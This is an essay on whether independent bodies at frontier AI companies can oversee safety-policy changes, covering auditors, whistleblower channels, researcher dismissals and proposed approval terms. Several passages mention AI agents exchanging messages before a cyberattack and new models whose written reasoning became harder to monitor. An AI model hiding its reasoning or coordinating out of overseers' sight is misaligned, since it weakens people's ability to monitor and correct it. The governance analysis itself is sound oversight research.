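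None of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, according to thezvi, who considers such checks the main purpose of embedded evaluators. METR has a broader remit at Anthropic, which covers safety practices and risk management as well as models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR could therefore check whether Anthropic has followed its safety policy, and a missed testing deadline like the one in 2024 would be fairly easy to spot.

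No announced assessment at either company is tied to a proposed change in the safety policy. A veto body could create that tie by refusing to vote until an outside evaluator had examined management's evidence. This might be quite practical at Anthropic, since METR's people are already in the building. METR would have to agree, probably make some time at short notice, and be willing to give the directors information it hadn't yet published.

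### What the law and the White House Accord require

All the arrangements described so far depend on the companies' consent. Illinois's SB 315, by contrast, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. From 2028, they must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the section of the law that requires the framework. Of all these arrangements, this one comes closest to a compulsory audit of a company's safety policy.

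The developer hires the auditor, so management could choose the auditor unless the board does so, as audit committees do for company accounts. Annual audits are also slow compared with how often the policies change. An auditor who arrived at Anthropic at the end of 2026 would be checking some rules that no longer existed. The audit would be a useful compliance record, but it would come too late to inform the votes that changed those rules.

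The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, subject to conditions. Those tests concern what a model can do, so a company could pass them while ignoring many of its own procedures.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November programme supports its commitments under the accord, and thezvi thinks the programme may well satisfy them. He is worried that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger promise.

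The voluntary accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). An external auditor would be much more useful to that committee if the auditor reported to it rather than to management. The six companies could agree to this without a new law.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is independent and well funded, but it has to rely on the company's answers. Meta, then called Facebook, set it up to review decisions about what people may post. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations. The board has its own staff, and a trust that Meta funded pays for it.

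In January 2021 Facebook asked its Oversight Board to review the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. Facebook didn't mention cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before the company removed them. The board learned of the programme only by asking whether Trump's account had gone through the ordinary process. It then recommended that Facebook publish error rates for cross-check. Facebook replied that this wasn't feasible, and described the programme as covering a "small number of decisions".

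In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, based on documents that former employee Frances Haugen had copied. The next month the board said in its transparency report that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook admitted that it shouldn't have referred to a small number of decisions. It explained, perhaps truthfully, that the number had seemed small to teams that handled millions of posts a day.

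The board was independent, had staff, and asked a good question, but it lacked audit access. With that access, someone working for it could have counted the users in an afternoon. Instead, it depended on an employee willing to copy internal documents and a newspaper willing to print them.

Publicity did help afterwards. Facebook promised to share documents about cross-check and asked the board to review the programme. The board found that cross-check seemed to serve the company's business interests more than its stated commitment to human rights, but it didn't publish this conclusion until December 2022, about nineteen months after the Trump decision. A committee that must approve or refuse a model release within a few weeks couldn't wait that long for the facts.

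## Can safety researchers inform the body directly?

Meta's Oversight Board learned the scale of the company's cross-check program only after an employee leaked documents to a newspaper. A direct channel could let a veto body hear from such an employee months earlier, without her having to break her employer's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both have reporting channels for staff, but most of these seem to go to management first.

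### What researchers know and why it gets lost

The people who run safety tests see problems before anyone writes a board paper. They know which tests failed and which they abandoned. At OpenAI in 2026, for example, Tomek Korbak was investigating why the company's newest models, the Astra class, had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. A committee deciding whether to release Astra would have wanted to know how much this worried him and whether his colleagues agreed.

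A warning can reach a company's top executives without reaching the veto body. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes emails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, raising concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company took no extra precautions. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. It isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) ever heard about the emails.

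Warnings also get lost when nobody wants to suppress them. An engineer's doubt is often long, technical and tentative, and each manager has to decide whether it is worth the next person's time. Suppose a doubt has to go through four managers to get from a tester to the committee, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on. It then reaches the committee only 24% of the time. The doubts that do arrive have probably been shortened and worded more confidently along the way. Boeing's staff also had channels for raising safety concerns, but those channels ended with management.

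### Complaints, briefings and questions

Employees can use a complaint channel to report misconduct, such as a breach of the safety policy. This works when the company has skipped a required test, but poorly when an employee only has doubts. An engineer who thinks a test is too easy isn't accusing anyone, and she may not want to file something that looks like an accusation.

Researchers can raise doubts more easily in a routine briefing without management. The committee meets the people who run the tests, perhaps every quarter and before each major release. Because these meetings are routine, researchers don't have to volunteer and don't stand out for attending. The New York Stock Exchange already requires audit committees to meet internal auditors and outside accountants separately from management. The committee would need to choose who attends, since management could otherwise send only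 its most optimistic researchers.

The body could also have the right to summon and question any employee. This would help it follow up on something odd, such as a document that OpenAI had refused to give an outside assessor. It would also give the employee some protection, since she could truthfully say that she had to answer. But the body has to know whom to summon. In May 2026 the SSC could hardly have summoned the team that had noticed agents exchanging messages, because it had no reason to know the team existed. Someone might have mentioned the messages at a routine briefing if asked about recent surprises.

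The SSC's published powers do not include this right. As written, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the committee require reports and information from the company's leadership. Some of its members also have an inspection right under Delaware law as directors, but it covers records, not interviews.

### Who reads a report first

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give staff who work on serious safety risks an internal process for anonymous reports. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must update her monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

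The company chooses who reads these reports first, and that person may well work for management, but the reports must then go to the directors. At OpenAI, the SSC members who also sit on the business's board should therefore see them, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, should get them through his right to the board's safety papers. The law doesn't mention such committees, so the SSC gets the reports only through its members' links to the board. The rule doesn't give Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) access, since its trustees aren't directors.

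The process is also slow, and its threshold is high. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The team that saw the agents' messages in May had no reason to expect harm on that scale. Even if someone had filed a report that week, the quarterly schedule would have lawfully allowed it to reach the directors after the attack in July. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which is too little notice for a quarterly process.

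OpenAI also has a policy on raising concerns, which lets employees report to a manager, human resources or legal staff, or an anonymous hotline. The Preparedness Framework directs staff who suspect a breach of it to the same policy. The first person to read a report is therefore normally either a hotline operator working for the company or someone who answers to management. Apart from SB 53's quarterly sharing, no publicly known rule requires these reports to be passed on to the SSC.

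Anthropic's process is more specific about the board. Under version 2.2 of its safety policy, staff could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of a possible breach. Anthropic promised to protect them from retaliation and to have a way to send reports about the officer's own conduct to a director. Other reports went first to the officer, who is one of the two people who propose changes to the policy. The officer would then regularly update the board on substantial cases and overall trends. The process did not include sending a copy to the LTBT.

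Letting someone in management read a report early is useful because an executive can have a broken monitor repaired the same day, while a committee may not meet for weeks. Sending the report to the executive and the committee at the same time would keep this advantage, unless the researcher is accusing that executive.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Korbak had been METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation and on tests of whether models behave as intended. Jasmine Wang had co-led the programme that writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

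The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. In August, Balesni and others had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't read. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped METR with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

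OpenAI says publicly that the researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It hasn't published what information it says they mishandled or who received it. The researchers say they never got a written explanation. The table gives their accounts of what OpenAI told them.

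| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked secrets | He had approval, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first |
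| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

These reasons don't fit well with OpenAI's public statements. Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to communication with METR, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that Wang's access to the email wasn't itself a problem. She also said Signal wasn't an approved app, but that its use wasn't the only reason. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

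In early October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, and they published the letter on 8 October. They explain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they chose these bodies because they "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also mentioned a rumour about a "shared board-level memo" and said nobody had ever put this allegation to them.

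OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They also promised to continue working with outside assessors and agreed that monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry. The researchers had written to the SSC, an independent committee, about management's conduct, but the only known public reply came from management. The SSC works in confidence, so it may have replied privately or looked into the case.

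The SSC would be well placed to find out who is right. OpenAI's research leaders said the company generally keeps individual employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the investigation, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a confidential committee. The committee could have asked OpenAI in October what the researchers shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. Twenty House Democrats have since asked those questions, according to Constantin.

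Korbak and his co-authors write that Balesni worked on the monitorability proposal "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". The Journal reports that he discussed it with one board member and one senior executive. Neither account names the director, who may or may not sit on the SSC, and the research leaders' statement doesn't mention the discussions. If Balesni is right, a researcher at OpenAI can already talk to a director, at least informally.

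There is no evidence that he lost his job over this conversation, but employees considering approaching a director can't be sure of that. They may also remember Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, reportedly over an alleged leak, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner claims that this was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board, as thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI's research leaders said in October that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

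Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns, though this is second-hand evidence from someone in a dispute with the company. OpenAI's research leaders replied that staff debate safety there every day and that these debates are often "highly critical". That was probably true before the dismissals. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Another 2026 petition for slower AI development had 394 signatures from OpenAI employees.

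Staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the dismissals, because they don't know what those reasons were. If they can't tell which conversation broke the rules, they will avoid many that are allowed. thezvi argues that statements of support won't reassure them, since OpenAI would make such statements whether or not it meant them. The SSC could measure the effect with an anonymous survey of the safety teams, run by someone outside the company.

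SB 53 may give little protection to researchers who report directly to a veto body. It protects a safety employee who reports a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. It is also unclear whether it covers a trustee or a committee member who isn't a director of the business.

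### What happens at other companies

Employees uncover much corporate wrongdoing, but far from all of it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding cases the companies revealed themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Of the employees who did so and whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The study covers only cases that became public, so it misses employees who told a director and got the problem fixed quietly. It also concerns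 fraud, where an employee often knows that something is wrong. A researcher with a doubt about a test has less evidence and probably less reason to take the risk of reporting it.

Stubben and Welch (2020) studied reports made within companies instead, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*. They used a hotline provider's records of more than a million internal reports from about 1,000 American listed companies. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting by staff was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

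The reports may not have caused the difference, since a well-run company could both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Most of the reports also had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But the result is a good reason not to be reassured when few reports come in. If the number of safety reports fell by half after the dismissals, for instance, the SSC should worry that staff had stopped reporting problems rather than assume that OpenAI had fewer of them.

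### Noise, leaks, grievances and bypassed managers

Many reports will turn out to be unimportant, and a part-time committee can't read everything. By the earlier estimate, the SSC's four original members might have 144 hours a quarter between them. Sixty reports that took an hour each would use up more than 40% of that. Someone has to sort them, and if that person works for management, the committee again depends on management to decide what it sees. This is one of the better arguments for giving the committee even one or two staff of its own.

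An employee who tells the SSC something hasn't leaked it, because the committee's proceedings are confidential. OpenAI has good reason to worry about leaks, so it should prefer this channel to one that runs through outside researchers or reporters. But a direct channel to the SSC wouldn't have prevented the October dispute. Korbak was talking to Greenblatt as part of his work on the investigation, not because he had no way to reach the board.

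Some reports will come from people who are angry about a promotion or afraid of being fired, but their complaints can still be accurate. The SSC can ask for the test record or the email behind a claim, and question a second person who saw the same thing. The 2023 board's experience with Ilya Sutskever's memo shows the risk of skipping these checks. The committee could also leave ordinary employment disputes to the company, but if the employee had already raised a safety concern, it could require OpenAI to show it the evidence before a dismissal took effect. If this rule had existed in September, the committee would have seen the case against the three researchers while it could still act.

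Managers may resent staff who go over their heads, and this would do some real damage. A head of testing who expects every disagreement to reach the committee might hold fewer open discussions or write less down. Routine briefings are better in this respect than complaints because everyone knows they are coming. The committee should normally let the manager answer before it acts, but it could act first if waiting would be dangerous or the manager might destroy evidence.

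The best-known proposal for AI companies, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, tries to address several of these problems together. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published it as an open letter in June 2024. They asked for a verifiably anonymous process for staff to raise risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and accepted that companies may protect trade secrets. Anonymity has limits in a small team, however. Perhaps a handful of people at OpenAI could have written a detailed report on why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and their managers would have known all of them.

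## Could such a body stop a harmful change to a safety policy?

A veto body has much less to examine when it judges a change to a safety policy than when it judges a release, where its staff, its auditors and the company's researchers can all examine the same model. The effect of a policy change may depend on a single word and may come a year later, on a model nobody has built yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their policies in ways that critics call harmful, and the published texts don't show whether an independent body objected.

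### Why a policy change is harder to judge than a release

In July 2026, Anthropic made a seemingly technical change to the threshold in its policy for AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold crossed if, for example, AI doubled the rate of progress. The new version specifies that the threshold isn't crossed if AI speeds up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic explained that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that this had proved difficult to define.

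However, Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" only if it crosses this threshold, and other promises depend on that term. Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model. It must also delay development in some circumstances if it has such a model and a clear lead over competitors. A director who read only the changed sentence would have missed that a narrower definition can postpone both duties.

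The director could not have tested whether the new definition was safe, because its safety depends on what Anthropic builds next, how managers use the extra freedom and what competitors do. Evaluations of today's models are relevant to those questions but can't settle them.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks, stronger requirements for safeguards and clearer guidance on decisions. The new version stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because OpenAI thought its usage rules and society-wide measures were better suited to it. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must announce that it is relaxing them, keep them stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully.

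Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The SSC can therefore object to a change, but the framework doesn't require its consent. The approval right the SSC has under the October 2025 memorandum may have changed this, though Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI never updated the framework to reflect the new powers.

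The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, came out in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. Not For Private Gain objects that the new document leaves out important promises. For example, it omits the Preparedness Framework's requirement that OpenAI halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI risks penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the new framework, so the missing promises may be harder for the state to enforce.

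The newer framework is weaker in some respects but broader in others. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, whereas the older framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework also covers harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

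The procedure for changing the newer framework gives the SSC little power. OpenAI's legal department oversees the procedure, and various executives and safety leaders can propose changes. OpenAI must present material updates to the committee "for oversight" and publish them with its reasons within 30 days. This requirement doesn't include asking for the committee's approval, and the committee could see an update after the decision. The framework also doesn't specify who decides whether an update is material. Neither document records whether anyone asked the SSC to approve the newer framework, or whether the committee objected.

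Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about the company's Astra model had made stronger safeguards more urgent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections.

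OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. According to Not For Private Gain, it hadn't done so when it made the designation, and was improvising safeguards that the framework should already have contained. (ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists only a formatting change to the newer framework's web page for 10 September.) OpenAI could reply that an expectation isn't a promise, and that it described the safeguards elsewhere. Either way, a body that could only refuse amendments would have had nothing to vote on, because the problem was that OpenAI hadn't amended the framework.

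### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 ended that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

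Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons. If one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by someone at Anthropic in a personal capacity, adds that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones.

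GovAI's analysts have mixed views of the change. They like that Anthropic's new Risk Reports let the company signal that industry-wide risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. They also see some value in a company being honest about a commitment it wouldn't keep. But the reports still rely largely on Anthropic's own account, and other developers could use the change as an excuse.

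Because Anthropic conceded that the situation hadn't arisen, a veto body could have made the obvious counter-proposal of keeping the pledge and adding an exception for when competitors were in fact racing ahead without safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 rule on competitors is roughly an exception of this kind. Anthropic's directors may have discussed such an exception, or they may have received only the finished text, as the Israeli boards almost always did.

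Anthropic's public change log doesn't record how the directors voted, what the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) advised or which papers either body received. So it doesn't show whether anyone objected to dropping the pledge. The entry for version 3.0 has two sentences, which describe a "comprehensive rewrite" and link to a summary elsewhere, while the 2025 change to a footnote about insiders got a full paragraph.

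Later versions made some improvements. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause even when its narrower promises don't require it to. Later that month, it let the LTBT request an outside review of any Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. The trustees may have demanded these powers after February, or management may have offered them. But a revision can also reduce a body's role. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a more flexible approach, partly because the tests changed so often that it thought having the board approve them in advance was impractical.

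### One amendment, worked through

The following hypothetical case is based on OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework. Suppose management wants to change the clause on outside testers to match the newer document. Under the existing clause, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants deeper testing, "when available and feasible, OpenAI will work with third-parties". Under the new wording, OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

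Under the old clause, a manager needed a reason to skip outside testing, and the new clause removes that requirement. Management can fairly argue that the old duty was already weak, since OpenAI decides when deeper testing is warranted and feasible.

Suppose OpenAI released 12 models last year and sent five of them to outside testers, who found serious weaknesses in two. OpenAI fixed both before launch. In its paper to the SSC, management writes that "outside testing delayed launches by nine days on average and did not reverse any launch decision". This is true, because the fixes allowed the launches to go ahead, but it makes the testing sound useless. If management sends out one model next year instead of five, and outside testers would have found weaknesses at the same rate, they will miss serious weaknesses in an average of 1.6 models. OpenAI's own staff might catch some of those.

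The table lists the information the SSC would need and where it could probably get it, assuming that its own staff can see company records and that the auditor's contract covers the subject.

| Fact | Who holds it | Management's papers alone | Own staff | Auditor | Direct contact with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact change, and which other clauses it affects | Lawyers and policy staff | Only if they include a marked-up text | Yes | Yes | Partly |
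| How often OpenAI used outside testers, and why it sometimes didn't | The Safety Advisory Group and testing teams | Perhaps the totals | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| What the outsiders found | The outsiders and OpenAI's safety teams | What management selects | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Why management wants the change now | Executives and lawyers | The official reason | Partly, from emails | Unlikely | Partly, as hearsay |
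| Which planned tests management would drop | Product and testing teams | Unlikely | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Whether the testing teams object | The teams themselves | Unlikely | Partly | Yes, if interviews are confidential | Yes |
| Whether good outside testers are available | The testing organisations | Management's opinion | Yes, by asking them | Yes | Partly |
| How dangerous future models will be | Nobody | No | No | No | No |

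If the committee had only management's papers, it could count on learning the official reason for the change and little else. Its own staff could find out most of what had already happened. OpenAI has promised to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decisions and reasoning, so at least some of the records should exist. Researchers would be most useful on what comes next, because they know which tests are scheduled and which ones a manager has been trying to cancel. An auditor would mostly confirm the same facts that staff could find, which is useful if the committee has no staff.

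The committee might also have to ask several people about the same risk. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says the leaders for each kind of risk report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, Jain is best placed to give the committee a full picture, and Jain is part of management.

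Management might have an innocent reason for preferring "may" to "will". SB 53 penalises a developer that breaks its published framework, so under "will" one missed test could become a legal violation. A careful lawyer would warn against the word even if the company intended to continue testing. The committee could propose a compromise in which OpenAI kept the duty, listed the exceptions, and sent the committee a written reason whenever it released a model without outside testing. This would address most of the lawyer's concern and leave a record. If management refused, the committee would have good reason to doubt that legal risk was its only reason for wanting "may".

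### Is information the main problem?

The worked case supports the view that information is the main constraint. A conscientious committee could read management's paper, believe every true sentence in it and approve a change that makes disasters more likely, because it would have no reason to refuse.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge is better evidence for the opposite view. Directors didn't need an auditor to tell them about the change, because the company explained it publicly. Each director's decision depended on how much she trusted competitors, how she weighed Anthropic's survival against the risks, and whether she was willing to oppose the founders. The trustees had no vote. More information about Anthropic's models might have improved the discussion, but it probably wouldn't have decided the outcome.

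Other evidence suggests that directors' motives matter a great deal. Chinese directors dissented more after regulators penalised a former colleague, though their board papers were presumably much the same. Boeing's directors didn't investigate after the first crash. Most directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the business's board, so a director who opposed a proposal in one role would have to work with its authors in the other. They also know that Altman returned within days of being dismissed in 2023.

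Information probably matters most for small changes, which can pass because nobody thinks they are worth an argument. Everyone can see a large change coming, so stopping it probably depends mostly on whether anyone has the motive and formal power to refuse it. Small changes are also more common. Most of the nine versions of Anthropic's safety policy adjusted definitions, deadlines or procedures.

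Information can also make it easier to refuse. A director who says "outsiders found serious weaknesses in two of the five models we sent them" is in a much stronger position than one who says she is uncomfortable with the word "may". She can defend her vote to colleagues, employees and investors, so she has less to fear from it. For this reason, I wouldn't treat information and courage as completely separate problems -

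 a nervous director with good evidence may still vote no.

The SSC could currently probably stop an obviously harmful change, if its approval right covers the text of the policy and its members are willing to use it. It would find a harmful one-word change much harder to spot. Anthropic's board could refuse either kind of change, but the LTBT could not.

### Refusing until satisfied

A body could also refuse every change until management answers all its questions. A strict standard can push management to produce better evidence, as the earlier burden-of-proof result showed. The SSC has already delayed releases while waiting for data, so the tactic is realistic. Delaying a policy change is usually less disruptive than delaying a release, because the old rule stays in force and no finished product is waiting.

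The main drawback is that the body also blocks good changes. Suppose management proposes ten changes a year, of which four tighten the rules and six loosen them, and two of those six are harmful. A body that refuses everything blocks the two harmful changes and eight good ones. If it is strict only about changes that loosen the rules, it blocks four good ones, and management can propose those again with better evidence.

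Changes that loosen a policy aren't always obvious. Anthropic described version 3.1 as mostly clarification, and it may well have been, but the body should make that judgement itself. A revision can also loosen some parts of a policy and strengthen others. Version 3.0 removed the pause pledge and introduced Risk Reports, so a director who could only accept or reject the whole revision would have had to give up the reports to keep the pledge. The right to vote on each part separately would solve this.

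Delay can be harmful too. OpenAI's framework did not specify safeguards for Critical models, and a committee that spent months perfecting the missing section would have prolonged the gap. The committee could reduce this delay by letting management tighten rules immediately and reviewing the wording afterwards.

A more serious risk is that management stops asking the body to approve changes. Management can reinterpret the policy without changing its text, or publish another document beside it. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group decides in unclear cases whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model at all. If the body refuses changes too readily, management may make more decisions in these ways, and the body would learn even less about them. It would then need access to records just to find out whether its refusals had any effect.

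Withholding approval until satisfied also works only if the members aren't satisfied too easily. If management presents the change from "will" to "may" as tidying up, they may have no questions and so see no reason to withhold approval.

### Minimum terms for informed consent

A written rule could require management to give members the important facts before each vote, whether or not they think to ask. The following draft is for any body that must approve policy changes.

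1. Management sends the body the old and new texts with every difference marked, and lists the other clauses whose effect would change. A new document or official interpretation on the same subject counts as a change. The body may vote on each change separately.
2. The body receives the complete papers at least 21 days before it votes. Management may tighten a rule at once. If a rule urgently needs loosening, the body may give a temporary approval that lapses after 30 days.
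3. The papers include a record of compliance with the existing rule, with every exception, missed deadline and reported breach.
4. Management asks the staff who work under the rule for their views and attaches the replies unedited. Staff may also write to the body directly.
5. The body may question any employee without a manager present, inspect the records behind any claim, and hire an outside expert at the company's expense.
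6. The chief executive signs a statement that the papers contain every fact known to management that could reasonably change a member's vote. If management withheld such a fact, the approval is void and the old rule applies again. The body decides whether the fact was important enough.

Most of these terms have a partial precedent at one of the two companies.

| Term | Closest precedent | What is missing |
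|---|---|---|
| Marked-up text | Both companies promise public change logs, OpenAI for material changes to its newer framework | The logs are for the public and needn't reach the body before it votes |
| Notice | California's attorney general gets 21 days' notice of certain corporate changes; the LTBT gets advance notice of some actions | Neither right is known to cover changes to the safety policy |
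| Compliance record | Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year and updates its board every quarter on reported breaches | Neither has to be ready before a vote on a policy change |
| Dissenting views | Anthropic sends its board and the LTBT internal feedback on Risk Reports | There is no such promise for policy changes |
| Access to staff and records | METR has broad access at Anthropic; the SSC can require reports from OpenAI's leadership | METR has no veto, and leadership writes the reports |
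| No valid consent without the material facts | A notice to California's attorney general doesn't count until it includes them | The rule protects the attorney general, not the SSC |

A 21-day notice period would have been practical even when Anthropic was revising its policy most often. Between February and July 2026, the shortest gap between versions was 27 days. A 30-day period would have been longer than two of the four gaps, though Anthropic could have combined some of the smaller revisions.

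The compliance record and the dissenting views should be the easiest terms to adopt, because Anthropic already collects similar material. The LTBT can already request an outside review of Risk Reports, and extending that right to proposed policy changes would need only a short amendment. Management is more likely to resist private interviews and the rule that voids an approval.

That last rule could backfire if executives protect themselves by sending the body thousands of pages, so the signed statement should come with a short list of the strongest facts against the change. The statement also can't cover a danger that management never looked for.

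Cancelling an approval also can't undo everything that happened under it. If OpenAI released a model without outside testing and criminals used it the next day, restoring the testing requirement a month later wouldn't help the victims. The SSC can halt releases, so it could guard against this by checking the first release under any loosened rule especially carefully. Anthropic's trustees have no general power to halt releases.
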